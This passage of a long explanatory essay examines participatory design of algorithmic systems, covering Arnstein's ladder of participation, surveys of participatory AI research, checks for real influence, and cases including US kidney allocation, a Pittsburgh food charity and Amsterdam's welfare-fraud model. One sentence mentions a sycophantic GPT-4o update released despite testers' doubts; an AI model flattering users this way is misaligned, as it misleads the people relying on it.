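| Delegated power | Citizen power | They have the deciding say over a plan |
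| Partnership | Citizen power | They negotiate and share decisions |
| Placation | Tokenism | A few hand-picked residents get seats, but officials decide |
| Consultation | Tokenism | They can give their views |
| Informing | Tokenism | Officials tell them about plans and rights |
| Therapy | Non-participation | Officials try to change their attitudes instead of the plan |
| Manipulation | Non-participation | They sit on committees that exist to win their support |

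Officials who only consult a community can hear its objections and carry on, but in a partnership they have to negotiate. Arnstein wrote that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless" and lets those in charge claim that they considered every side.

Seats on a committee can hide this difference. Suppose three patients sit on an eleven-member board that decides by majority vote whether a clinic will overbook. They can win only if at least three of the other eight members vote with them. If the rules instead required the patient members' consent to overbooking, they could stop it themselves.

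Arnstein classed all consultation as tokenism because residents had no assurance that officials would act on their views. This seems too strict. Officials sometimes change their plans after hearing objections, and a consultation with a real chance of changing those plans is not token, even if residents have no vote.

### Unpaid work and co-optation

People often contribute to AI systems without knowing it. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out that you improve a company's systems when you label photographs to prove you are human or when your phone reports how fast traffic is moving. They call this "participation as work" and argue that companies should ask for consent, offer an alternative and pay people.

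Sloane and colleagues use "participation as consultation" to describe short projects in which designers ask for views at moments the designers choose. Participation as justice, in contrast, is a long-term partnership that benefits both sides and puts marginalised groups at the centre of the design. They doubt that a company under pressure to make profits can achieve such a partnership.

They also explain why a good consultation can lose its value as a product spreads. Software is profitable partly because a company can sell it in new places at little extra cost. A supplier might consult patients carefully in one city and then sell the product to clinics in fifty others, where patients have different needs and nobody has consulted them. Repeating the consultation everywhere would reduce the saving.

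Birhane and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or its sister company DeepMind, worry about co-optation, in which a powerful organisation uses people's participation for its own ends. Their example is from the 1920s, when British colonial administrators governed through local chiefs, which made imposed rule look as if people had consented to it.

Even when participants control a project, outsiders can exploit its results. More than 400 people from over 20 countries organised themselves online to build translation tools for African languages. They voted on meeting agendas, moved freely between roles, and produced benchmarks for translating English into 39 languages. But companies with more data and computing power could use the results to improve their own products without giving the speakers anything. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language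 over ten days. To guard against such use, they refused to share the data with companies and insisted that any technology built with it must directly benefit Māori people.

Participants can also improve a system without having any say over its purpose. Birhane and colleagues discuss exercises in which people help document datasets. Better documentation may make an AI system more accurate, but if a government uses the system to target refugees, the added accuracy harms them.

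### What surveys of practice have counted

For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues analysed 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design AI systems, and interviewed 12 of the people who wrote them. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface, for example how the system explains its results. Only eight let them help shape the system's scope and purpose. Eight, not necessarily the same ones, took their input on technical choices such as the type of model, the quantity it should optimise or the threshold for a decision. Even then, the designers could presumably reject that input.

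Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the projects. Only 18 papers described meeting the same people more than once, and three described keeping community members involved throughout. No project let participants rule out AI. This partly reflects the sample, since a project whose participants rejected AI would probably not have led to a paper about designing it.

The interviews suggest that many researchers wanted to do more but lacked the time, money or authority. One admitted using "participatory" to mean two hours of participation. Another had started with the people who were easiest to contact, and regretted leaving out those the system should have helped most.

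Companies do not appear to have given participants more power. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine people at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. They concluded that the companies' piecemeal efforts gave participants no power over decisions. Interviewees most often mentioned consulting outsiders, who were generally specialists rather than members of the public. One interviewee recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

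Most of these interviewees were already interested in participation, so they were more likely than their colleagues to know of stronger examples. Still, 12 interviews cannot represent an industry, and companies had little incentive to publicise what they had tried. The study also does not cover what companies have done since.

Even academic work that explicitly aims at justice may share little power. Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026), in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, searched a large computing archive for articles from January 2019 to July 2025 on participatory AI, design and justice, and kept 26 of the 202 they found. In ten of the 26, the relationship was mainly an exchange of information. Five tried to establish a partnership with shared power, or argued for one.

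These figures are rough. The articles usually didn't describe how participation worked, so the reviewers had to infer it. Elsewhere, the review cites two of the ten articles in the information group as examples of a "truly symmetrical partnership". Many of the 26 articles are theoretical, including a later version of the critique by Sloane and colleagues, so they had no participants who could have gained power.

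*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), an atlas of 131 projects, is more encouraging. It classes 39 as community-led, 26 as co-design, 22 as participatory governance, three as co-governance and only six as public consultation. People helped formulate the problem in 85 projects, but helped develop the model in nine.

However, the atlas includes only projects whose public documents show some way for affected people or front-line workers to influence decisions. It therefore leaves out the weakest exercises and cannot show how common real influence is. Its searches were mainly in English and German, and half the projects are in North America or Europe. Its labels also describe how a project was organised, which may not show who got their way when people disagreed.

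None of these surveys counts how often participation changed a system. Delgado and colleagues recorded what participants could comment on, and the atlas recorded evidence of influence but didn't total the resulting changes. The available figures suggest that sharing power over an AI system's purpose is unusual, but they don't measure how much difference such sharing makes.

### Five checks

The failures in these surveys suggest five questions a community can ask about any consultation. The table applies them to a clinic considering software to predict missed appointments.

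| Question | Sign of a token exercise | Sign of real influence |
|---|---|---|
| Did it begin before the objective was fixed? | Patients first meet after the clinic has bought the software | Patients help decide which problem to solve |
| Could participants alter the agenda? | The clinic asks only about the wording of reminders | Patients can add overbooking or transport |
| Could they say no? | The clinic will go ahead whatever they say | Overbooking requires their consent |
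| Can each piece of advice be traced to a decision? | The clinic publishes a summary of "themes" | It answers every recommendation and gives reasons |
| Did their role continue after launch? | The panel disbands | The panel sees waiting times and can reopen the decision |

The first question is often the easiest to answer, because contracts and meetings have dates. If the clinic signed the contract in March and invited patients in May, the patients were probably too late to question the purchase. Early consultation does not guarantee influence, though. Of the 26 articles that Lupetti and colleagues reviewed, 18 focused on the early stage of defining the problem, but far fewer described attempts to share power.

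Control of the agenda matters because a deployer can ask only harmless questions and then accept every answer. Patients who would rather have a later bus than a better reminder need to be able to say so and have it discussed. Participants can also ask for a say in how the process runs, including who chairs it and who writes the summary. Delgado and colleagues found no project that had discussed this with participants at an early stage.

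The power to refuse can cover a whole system or only some of its uses. Patients might reject appointment software altogether, or accept it for reminder calls but forbid its use for overbooking. A deployer that only promises to "take objections seriously" has given them neither power. In Amsterdam, for example, officials tested a welfare-fraud model even though a council representing benefit recipients had opposed it. A veto that nobody has used is harder to judge, because managers may have dropped their worst ideas when they expected a refusal. To check for this, participants can compare proposals from before and after the veto existed.

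The share of advice a deployer accepts is not enough to show how much influence the advisers had. Suppose patients make 40 recommendations to a clinic. Thirty concern the wording and timing of reminders, and the clinic accepts them all. The other ten concern overbooking, which matters most to the patients, and the clinic rejects them all. The clinic can truthfully announce that it adopted 75 per cent of patients' recommendations, even though patients had no effect on its overbooking decision.

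The clinic may also have planned some of the changes anyway. If it published its draft plan before the consultation, patients could compare it with the final version. A change that matches their advice, and that the clinic had previously argued against, is much better evidence of influence than one that was already in the draft.

A continuing role matters because objectives change after launch. Facebook changed the weights in its feed several times, and a panel that had approved the first version would have known little about the later ones. Participation can also outlast the system. For *RelAItionship Building* (2025), Kim, Balloli and colleagues interviewed five AI researchers and practitioners. Three said that tools they had made for non-profit partners were no longer in use after the handover. In some cases the researchers had moved to other universities, or the organisation had changed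 how it collected data.

A project can pass some of these checks and fail others, and none of the surveys tested whether projects that pass them serve people better. If a community has time for only one question, it should probably ask what the deployer will do if participants disagree with the objective. If the deployer can't describe any circumstances in which it would change its plans, it is not offering real influence.

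### A ledger for tracing influence

The fourth check takes a lot of work when a system has many versions and suppliers. To make it easier, Mushkani (2026) proposes a Participation Ledger in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*. This shared digital record links people's contributions to the changes developers made, and then to tests of whether those changes worked.

Suppose residents use an image generator at a workshop about a new public square, and notice that its pictures leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. The ledger would work as follows:

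1. It stores the complaint, the contributor's role, what they consented to and how much they were paid.
2. Developers record the change they made in response.
3. They attach a test, such as a fixed set of requests to the image generator and a guide for scoring the pictures.
4. Someone runs the test on every new version and records the result.
5. If a later version fails, an authorised community representative can issue a "capability voucher" asking the deployer to pause that feature.

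"Participation credits" would record when a contributed test proved useful again, so the deployer could pay people for its continuing value. Repeating the test is probably the best part of the design, because it turns a comment made at one workshop into a lasting requirement and would show if an update had undone the improvement.

Nobody has yet shown that the ledger works in practice. Mushkani wrote a data format and checked that representative entries fitted it, but reports no use of the ledger by a public body or company. The "four deployed cases" in the paper's summary are earlier urban projects whose documents Mushkani examined to work out what a ledger should contain. Only one specified how it paid participants. Three partly documented the links between contributions and changes, and the fourth did not document them at all.

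The ledger also can't create power by itself. A voucher would stop a feature only if a contract or the deployer's own release rules gave it that effect. The entries record the reasons developers give for a change, so developers could credit residents for one that was already planned. Mushkani warns that organisations might focus on filling in the fields, and that a detailed record could expose people who complain. Pseudonyms and limited access would reduce that danger but make the record harder for outsiders to check.

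A small group could get much of the benefit from a spreadsheet with columns for the date, the advice, the deployer's reply, the reason for it and the result of any later test. Keeping its own copy would also protect the group if the deployer later changed its account of what happened.

### Is it always better to share power?

Consultation can improve a system without transferring any power. Interviewees on product teams told Groves and colleagues that people give clearer feedback when they can discuss a particular product. Advice can even affect a system's aim. After people with no veto objected, US officials abandoned a plan to favour kidney patients who would gain the most years of life. Some community groups in Kim and colleagues' interviews also gained funding, better data collection or knowledge of AI.

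A clinic that wants to know whether its reminders are clear can just ask patients, provided it doesn't present their answers as approval of overbooking. But a deployer can easily override advice when it has a reason to go ahead. OpenAI, for example, released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts.

Participation also takes time, which is hardest for poorer people to give up. At the average logged-in pay in the UK Uber audit, a driver would lose about £192 in earnings by attending six two-hour meetings. Community organisations also have to find staff time, and one of Kim and colleagues' interviewees questioned whether some projects place an undue burden on them. Paying people helps, but researchers reported that funding for this kind of work is hard to get.

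People can have real influence over a system without making every decision about it. Drivers, for example, could have a binding say over the pay formula without discussing the colour of the app's buttons. A vote on one important decision may take less of their time than a series of workshops with no binding outcome. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that full participation would mean people coming to the office and making every decision, leaving them no life of their own. Delgado and colleagues rightly call this a straw man.

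A more fundamental objection concerns who has the right to decide. Himmelreich's *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. Birhane and colleagues, who support participation, accept that some decisions belong to democratic institutions, especially those involving major public concerns or the coercive enforcement of law. In a democracy, decision-makers answer to citizens, and a panel convened by a company can't replace that accountability.

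This objection is strong for a welfare-fraud system. Claimants know best what a wrongful investigation does to a family, but taxpayers and other claimants also have a stake in how the office spends its money. The objection is weaker for Uber's pay formula, which no elected body sets, or for a clinic's overbooking threshold, which councillors may never hear about. Participation and elections can also work together, as they do in Oakland's reviews of surveillance technology.

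People who volunteer may not speak for everyone else. Birhane and colleagues note that the people left out are typically the worst-off, including those with little free time, low literacy or no useful contacts. The way organisers recruit can make this worse. Kim and colleagues looked at 37 AI projects and found that researchers usually began the recruitment and most often worked through organisations. All five of their interviewees relied heavily on personal networks. A charity's director may be easy to reach and well informed, but also has to consider the charity's priorities.

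Volunteers don't need to be typical of their community to find a fault. One claimant with two payslips could show that Universal Credit had counted two months' wages in one month. But when volunteers choose between steadier hours and higher peak pay for 10,000 couriers, their preferences may not match those of the rest. For that kind of choice, a community needs a vote, a random sample or representatives its members can remove.

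## When has participation changed what a system aims for?

Affected people rarely get to change what a system is for, but a few cases are documented in detail. The best documented is a ten-year argument over who should receive donated kidneys in the United States. Two later projects, at a food charity in Pittsburgh and in villages in India, tried to build people's judgements into the systems.

### Ten years of argument over kidneys

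When someone dies and their kidneys become available for transplant, a computer ranks the patients who could receive them, using a scoring rule rather than machine learning. A committee decides how many points each fact about a patient is worth, and a patient could check the total with a calculator. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rule nationwide. In the early 2000s, the rule depended mainly on how long a patient had been on the waiting list. This seemed fair to many people. It also meant that a kidney likely to last for decades could go to someone with only a few years to live, while a young patient got one that would soon need replacing.

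In 2004 OPTN's board asked for a study of a different objective, life years from transplant (LYFT). In its simplest form,

LYFT = expected survival with this kidney − expected survival on dialysis

where dialysis is treatment by a machine that filters the blood. Suppose a 25-year-old would live another 40 years with the kidney and 20 without it, and a 55-year-old would live 16 years with it and 8 without. The younger patient gains 20 years and the older one gains 8, so a rule that maximises LYFT gives the kidney to the younger patient, even if the older one has waited much longer.

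In a panel discussion transcribed in *Voices in the Code* (Hendrix, 2023), David Robinson, a scholar of technology policy, summarises his book of the same name about what happened next. On 8 February 2007 the network presented the idea at a public forum in Dallas. About 200 people came and another 150 joined remotely, according to Transplant Headquarters' *Kidney Allocation and Age* (2007). A graph showed them that the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would rise from 7 to 23 per cent, while the share going to people in their fifties would fall by about half. In return, recipients would live an extra 11,457 years in total, the Sun Journal (2007) reported. Mark Stegall, the surgeon who led the group behind the proposal, said that after seeing that figure he found it hard to argue against pursuing it.

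Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer, had polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that slowly destroys the kidneys, and had stayed fit enough to run marathons. LYFT would have given him a much better chance of a transplant if his kidneys had failed when he was younger. He argued that the plan would in effect punish him for having made them last. He thought older patients were entitled to a fair chance, and he disputed that the system's purpose should be to add years of life. Replying that LYFT punishes nobody, and that a kidney simply adds fewer years at 54, would not address this objection because it assumes that adding years is the purpose.

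### Why the first plan failed

OPTN dropped LYFT, but accounts of why differ. Robinson partly credits objections like Grawe's, which many other patients and advocates shared. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) instead cites complexity. A patient's rank could change greatly from one kidney to the next, and hospitals worried that they could not keep everyone on their lists medically ready for surgery. Transplant surgeons were also divided. In *Moving kidney allocation forward*, Freeman, Matas and colleagues gave their professional society's view that there was no clear agreement on using LYFT.

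Because the patients had powerful allies, nobody can say whether they would have succeeded alone. But the committee did take their concern seriously. OPTN's *Interim Report to the Board of Directors* (2013) describes older patients' access as a particular concern throughout the process.

Patients' organisations and surgeons' societies took part in a second forum, in St Louis in January 2009. Participants recommended that the committee consider matching by age, which would be simpler. In February 2011 the committee published a plan to offer the best fifth of kidneys first to the fifth of patients likely to live longest after a transplant, and the rest first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. That August the committee heard that age matching might break the Age Discrimination Act, because it used age as an arbitrary dividing line. John Friedewald, who chaired the committee, told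 KFF Health News that the objection came from the Department of Justice.

The committee kept matching for the best kidneys but dropped the 15-year rule. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System* (2013), a set of slides for the board, gives forecasts for each approach. At the time, people over 50 made up 63 per cent of the waiting list.

| Approach | Extra years of life gained each year | Share of kidneys going to people over 50 |
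|---|---|---|
| LYFT, with kidneys shared nationally | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Best kidneys matched by expected survival, the rest by age | 15,223 | 46% |
| Best kidneys matched by expected survival only (adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

Between LYFT and the adopted rule, the share for people over 50 rose by 23 percentage points, and the projected gain fell by 17,414 years of life a year, or about 757 years for each point. Roughly three-quarters of the rise in share came with the move away from LYFT, after patients and hospitals objected, and the rest came with the end of age matching, after the legal objection. These figures come from simulations, and the LYFT figure is much higher than the one people saw in Dallas, so the forecasts clearly depended on the details of each version. Even so, the objective had changed a great deal, since the committee settled for about a third of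 the gain projected under LYFT in order to protect older patients' chances.

### The rule that took effect in 2014

The new rule uses a formula to estimate how long adults will live after a transplant, based on their age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any previous transplant. OPTN fitted the formula to past patients' records with ordinary statistics. The formula is only moderately accurate, scoring 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the rule uses it only to identify the fifth of patients expected to live longest. Four-fifths of kidneys still go mainly by waiting time.

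OPTN invited comments on this version in late 2012 and received 225, of which 54 per cent were in favour and 43 per cent against. Forty-three opponents were worried about older patients, and 29 mentioned polycystic kidney disease. The committee replied that the rule had no age limit and a healthy 50-year-old who was not yet on dialysis could still reach the top fifth. This was true, but the board's slides show that nobody on the list aged 56 or over was in that group. The committee also forecast that transplants for people aged 50 to 64 with polycystic disease would fall from 475 to 412 a year. It changed a requirement about consent forms but made no change for these patients.

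People with the same disease raised much the same objection in 2007 and 2012, but a major change followed only in 2007. This is some of the best evidence that early participation matters. The comparison is imperfect because by 2012 the committee had already removed the largest losses for older patients and had less reason to give way again.

The new way of counting waiting time may have mattered more for fairness between racial groups. Patients used to earn points only from the day they joined the list, so those with good doctors, who were more often white, started earlier. The new rule also counts time on dialysis before joining. For example, if two patients start dialysis on the same day, but one joins the list immediately and the other joins three years later, the old rule would give them 5 and 2 points after five years on dialysis, at one point a year. The new rule gives them both 5.

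Some doctors objected that patients who had sought a transplant promptly would lose their advantage, and a member of another committee suggested capping the extra time. The kidney committee found that a cap would disproportionately harm minority patients, and kept the rule unchanged. It also continued to let patients with very poor kidney function join the list before they needed dialysis. A patient whose doctor listed them a year before they needed dialysis would have 6 points in the example, so good medical care still brought an advantage.

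Robinson showed a graph in which the transplant rates of different racial groups on the list moved closer together after 2014. That is encouraging, but the waiting-time change can't be credited with all of it, because the same reform gave patients with blood type B, many of whom are Black, access to more kidneys. The graph also covers only people who had managed to join the list.

### What the kidney debate left out

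The debate barely addressed two large problems. One was getting onto the waiting list. Transplant centres decide whom to list, and they may turn away patients who seem likely to struggle with care after surgery, since poor results count against the centre. The other was geography. Organs went first to patients within fixed local zones, so two equally ill people in different states could have very different chances of getting one. Robinson found scarcely any mention of the zones in the voluminous records of the debate. The formula's visible trade-off between age groups had drawn attention away from them.

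A lawsuit did more to change the role of geography in organ allocation than ten years of meetings. Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued in 2017 because a lung that became available just across the border would go to a New Jersey patient even if that person was less ill. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) recounts that the organisation running the system then replaced the fixed boundaries with a radius around each donor's hospital. Robinson notes that a court acted on key questions in a few days. For kidneys, the public could comment on removing the old zones until October 2019, according to a letter from the head of the federal agency that oversees transplants (Engels, 2019, *Eliminate the Use of DSA and Region in Kidney Allocation Policy*). Circles of 250 nautical miles replaced the zones in March 2021.

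OPTN later corrected another racial disadvantage. Many hospitals had used a formula that gave Black patients a higher estimate of kidney function than other patients with the same blood test results, so Black patients qualified for the waiting list later. OPTN banned the formula in 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to identify the affected patients and apply to restore their lost waiting time. In 2024 it also stopped counting a donor's race when estimating how long a kidney would last. These problems had not been prominent in the argument over LYFT, which suggests that a single round of participation, even a long one, will miss some important problems.

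### Letting people's models vote

In Pittsburgh, researchers tried to build people's views into an algorithm. The charity 412 Food Rescue takes surplus food from shops and other donors and asks volunteers to drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its staff chose the recipients by hand, often picking whichever was most convenient. On a busy day, each dispatcher managed more than 100 donations. A fifth of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would spread food more fairly, but its staff weren't sure how to balance need against driving distance.

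For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked on this for a year with three staff members, eight recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers or couples. None of the participants had a programming background. The researchers used earlier interviews to choose eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate where the recipient's clients lived, and the number of weeks since its last donation.

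Each person then answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation. Software used the answers to estimate how much weight the person gave each factor. If a volunteer kept choosing a poorer neighbourhood despite a longer drive, the software would give poverty more weight relative to travel time. It could then score any recipient by a weighted sum, much as social media companies score posts.

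Many participants also wrote a scoring rule of their own. Fifteen people compared their rule with the model the software had learned from their choices, and ten preferred the model. One man chose his own rule, although it predicted 76 per cent of his later choices and the model predicted 90 per cent, because he thought policy should follow from principles. One of the charity's staff wrote a rule that favoured poor areas, but her case-by-case choices gave more weight to travel time. She chose the model because she thought it reflected how the work had to be done. The way researchers ask people about their values can therefore affect which objective the system is given.

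For every donation, each person's model ranked all the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings by the Borda rule. With *m* options, each voter gives *m* − *k* points to the option they rank in position *k*, and the option with the highest total wins. Here is an invented example with three voters.

| Recipient | Staff member | Volunteer | Food pantry worker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
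| Nearby church | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pantry across town | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Distant shelter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With equal votes, the pantry across town wins because everyone ranks it first or second. But in Pittsburgh, nearly all the participants thought influence should depend on a person's role, and their average answers gave staff 46 per cent of the vote, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. There were three staff and eight recipient organisations, so each staff member had about five times the influence of each recipient organisation. If the staff member in the table had five votes, the nearby church would win by 10 points to 8.

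The participants chose these weights themselves, so the charity was not simply holding on to power. But the people who ate the food had no vote. The charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers thought recipients knew too little about how deliveries worked, so staff at the pantries and shelters represented them.

### A good simulation and a simpler tool

The researchers ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations the charity had handled in 2018. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all. *WeBuildAI* reports that the index fell from 68 under the human dispatchers to 42 under the algorithm. The share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least rose from 5 per cent to about 20. More food went to poor areas, and the median distance still fell, from 6.15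 miles to 5.5.

The algorithm's allocations were only simulated. It checked whether a recipient was open and took that type of food, but nobody had to answer the phone, accept the delivery or find a volunteer to drive there. The dispatchers had faced all of these problems, so the comparison probably favors the algorithm. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of participation, because choosing recipients at random produced an even lower Gini index, 32, and the researchers did not test an algorithm that staff had designed without consulting anyone.

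The charity later began using a tool called Suggested Nonprofits. Food Rescue Hero, the platform that provides it, says research with Lee was the starting point. The tool first removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then moves others up the list if they are nearby or haven't had a delivery recently. A dispatcher makes the final choice. The platform's account doesn't mention personal models or voting. According to the platform, the tool leaves out local data on food insecurity because some areas served by its partner charities lack consistent figures.

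This omission changes the objective to spreading deliveries more evenly, which is fairer than choosing recipients by convenience but is not the same as helping those in greatest need. Every participant had wanted to favour areas with more poverty and worse access to food, but a rarely served organisation in a comfortable suburb can now outrank one served more often in a poor district.

In *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge says that deliveries to the quarter of sites that received the fewest have doubled since the tool's launch. Ridge works for the platform. Some of the rise would probably have happened anyway, because sites tend to get busier after an unusually quiet period and newly registered ones start from almost nothing. A comparison with similar charities that had not yet adopted the tool would help to show how much of the rise is due to it.

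Researchers still use the participants' choices. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses 45 decisions from each of 19 participants. Volunteers at the charity now influence its operations in a more limited way. *RescueLens* describes software that sorts volunteers' feedback and suggests which donors and recipients the staff should contact about problems.

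### Wells, caste and village councils

The Indian project, Commons Connect, began with a complaint about who got public money. A national job-guarantee scheme pays for wells, ponds and small dams in rural areas, and village councils help decide where they go. Some councils skipped the public meetings where these decisions should be discussed, and influential families dominated others. *Materialising Equity in Community-Centric AI Tools* (Ganapathy, Heeks and Iazzolino, 2026) examines how a non-profit based at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi tried to help poorer residents make their case.

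Machine learning plays a modest part, analysing satellite images to map water, crops and changes in the landscape. Local stewards, who are often young, then visit each settlement and add what the images don't show, such as which households use a well and whether it needs repair. They also record caste, the inherited social rank that still affects access to land and water. Residents discuss the results and agree on a list of requests, which the tool turns into a report for the council.

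One steward described a settlement where the most disadvantaged castes and tribes had two wells while other groups had ten. A map of twelve wells would not have shown this difference, so the added information changed the question from how many wells a village had to who could use them. Staff told stewards not to trust the software blindly, and one steward said they accepted the villagers' account when the map was wrong.

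The stewards gained the most influence. They learned to read the maps and prepare plans, which only experts had done before. Residents of outlying lower-caste settlements also gained a chance to speak close to home. Some lived 2.5 kilometres from the village centre and didn't attend the main meetings, and others found it hard to speak in front of officials.

Local power limited what they could achieve. The councils still approved or rejected the requests, and the study doesn't show that any well or pond was built somewhere else as a result. It also doesn't document any specific request that powerful families blocked. The non-profit hoped that a digital record of requests would make it harder for councils to ignore people, but in November 2025 the final report was available only in English, which many of those people could not read. Most residents also depended on the stewards to use the tool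 for them.

Ganapathy and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the project made the distribution of resources fairer. They spoke to 58 people, only 25 of them ordinary community members, and the organisations running the project arranged the visits. Their evidence is stronger on how planning meetings changed than on who received water.

### How much influence did people have?

The table applies the five checks for real influence to each case.

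| Check | Kidney allocation | Food charity | Indian villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early start | Yes, more than seven years before the new rule | Yes, though the charity already wanted an algorithm | Yes for village plans, but the non-profit set the tool's purpose |
| Control of the agenda | Partial, since geography stayed off it | Partial, since researchers selected the factors | Residents could add needs and correct the map |
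| Power to refuse | None for patients | None, since dispatchers had the final say | Residents could reject the tool's advice but not a council's decision |
| Advice traceable to decisions | Mostly, through published comments and replies | Yes in the prototype, no in the later tool | The tool recorded requests, but their outcome is unclear |
| Continuing role | Yes, through annual reports and new consultations | Feedback, but apparently no vote | Residents could still give feedback during the pilot |

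Kidney patients probably had the most effect on a working system, even though they had no vote on the final rule. The food charity's participants had a more direct say because the algorithm used their own weights, but that version was a prototype. Formal control over a design has little effect if the organisation later installs a different one. Participants in a similar project could ask the deployer to promise in writing to explain any change to the factors they chose.

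### What the successes have in common

In all three cases, people got involved while important choices were still open, and they could see what was at stake. A 54-year-old could see from the Dallas graph what would happen to people his age, which a list of formulas would not have shown him. Robinson stresses that this took money and staff, including a separate organisation that analysed the system and published reports ordinary people could follow. In Pittsburgh, participants saw graphs of their own and other groups' priorities, and staff learned that volunteers cared less about short drives than the staff had assumed. The Indian villagers had maps of their own wells.

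None of the deployers stood to profit from the old objective. OPTN could give up thousands of forecast life years without losing revenue, whereas Uber would lose money if it gave drivers a larger share of each fare. But non-profit organisations have interests too. Hospitals disliked the extra work LYFT would have caused, and this happened to help older patients. If the simplest rule for hospitals had been the worst for people in their fifties, Grawe's speech might have achieved less.

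These shared features are plausible causes of success, but three cases chosen because something changed can't show that they caused it. If 80 per cent of participation projects were run by organisations with no profit motive, three successes picked at random would all come from such organisations about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), even if the profit motive had no effect on success. Failed projects may also have had early timing and clear forecasts, so those features may not explain the successes either.

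Participation isn't always necessary to change a system's aim, either. The company behind the US health-care algorithm that ranked patients by cost tested a better objective without involving patients, after researchers showed it that the algorithm was racially biased. In the kidney case, legal advice ended age matching, even though many experts thought matching by age was fairer than ignoring it.

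Comparisons within a case are more informative than the list of shared features. OPTN's records show what the committee proposed, who objected and what it proposed next. They also show that the same complaint had less effect in 2012 than in 2007. To find out how much timing, forecasts and the lack of a profit motive each contribute, researchers would also need similar records from projects that had these advantages but did not change their objectives.

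## When were people consulted and the aim left standing?

Officials who consult people about a system may respond by changing its details, such as which facts about a person it uses, or by changing its aim, as the US transplant network did when it gave up trying to maximise life years. They may also abandon the system, but the people who opposed it still have to live with whatever replaces it. The city of Amsterdam, Boston's public schools and Allegheny County in Pennsylvania all consulted people about systems that would affect them. None changed the overall aim of its system in response, although Amsterdam abandoned its system and Boston abandoned most of its plan.

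### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks each application for welfare benefits and can refer it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the choice of whom to investigate. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

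City officials knew how badly such a project could go. A court had stopped the national SyRI system in 2020, and the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which officials, guided partly by an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child-benefit fraud. Smart Check's designers therefore chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. The version they tried out used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It did not use gender, nationality or age.

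The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It predicted whether staff would judge an application "investigation worthy", a proxy label that the city admitted was open to interpretation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which describes journalists' tests of the model, reports that more than half of the training cases carried this label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A model trained on such cases will tend to flag too many applicants unless its designers set a high enough cut-off. Smart Check flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

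### The Participation Council says no

In autumn 2021 city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. Its members remained unconvinced after two more meetings, and in March 2022 they advised the city to stop. The city's summary of the project on openresearch.amsterdam lists their reasons. They thought it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of possible fraud. They also objected that the city would process a lot of personal data to catch very few people, and that it was using algorithms on residents without transparency or democratic control.

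The council estimated that about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so 1,600 applications would include about 48 fraudulent ones. To find them, the city would have to process the data of some 1,550 other people. This somewhat understates the case for the model, which was also meant to detect honest mistakes that could leave people in debt. But the objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate and unbiased model, because it would process the same people's data.

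The city took the advice it could follow without giving up the project. It dropped age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, and it reduced the number of facts the model used. It kept the aim and the plan to try the model on real applicants. On Arnstein's ladder, the council never got above the rungs she called tokenism.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the whole elected city council would ever have supported Smart Check. He thinks its members were too emotional about the benefits system and afraid of another scandal. He may be right, but then elected politicians should have settled the disagreement, and they had little chance to. Council members heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, after years of work and in the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the city was clearly informing them rather than asking them to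 vote. The city had approval from its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, but none of these represented benefit recipients.

### One bias replaces another

In May 2022 the city tested the first model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. To judge the results, officials had to choose a definition of fairness. They compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. According to Lighthouse Reports, the first model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch ones.

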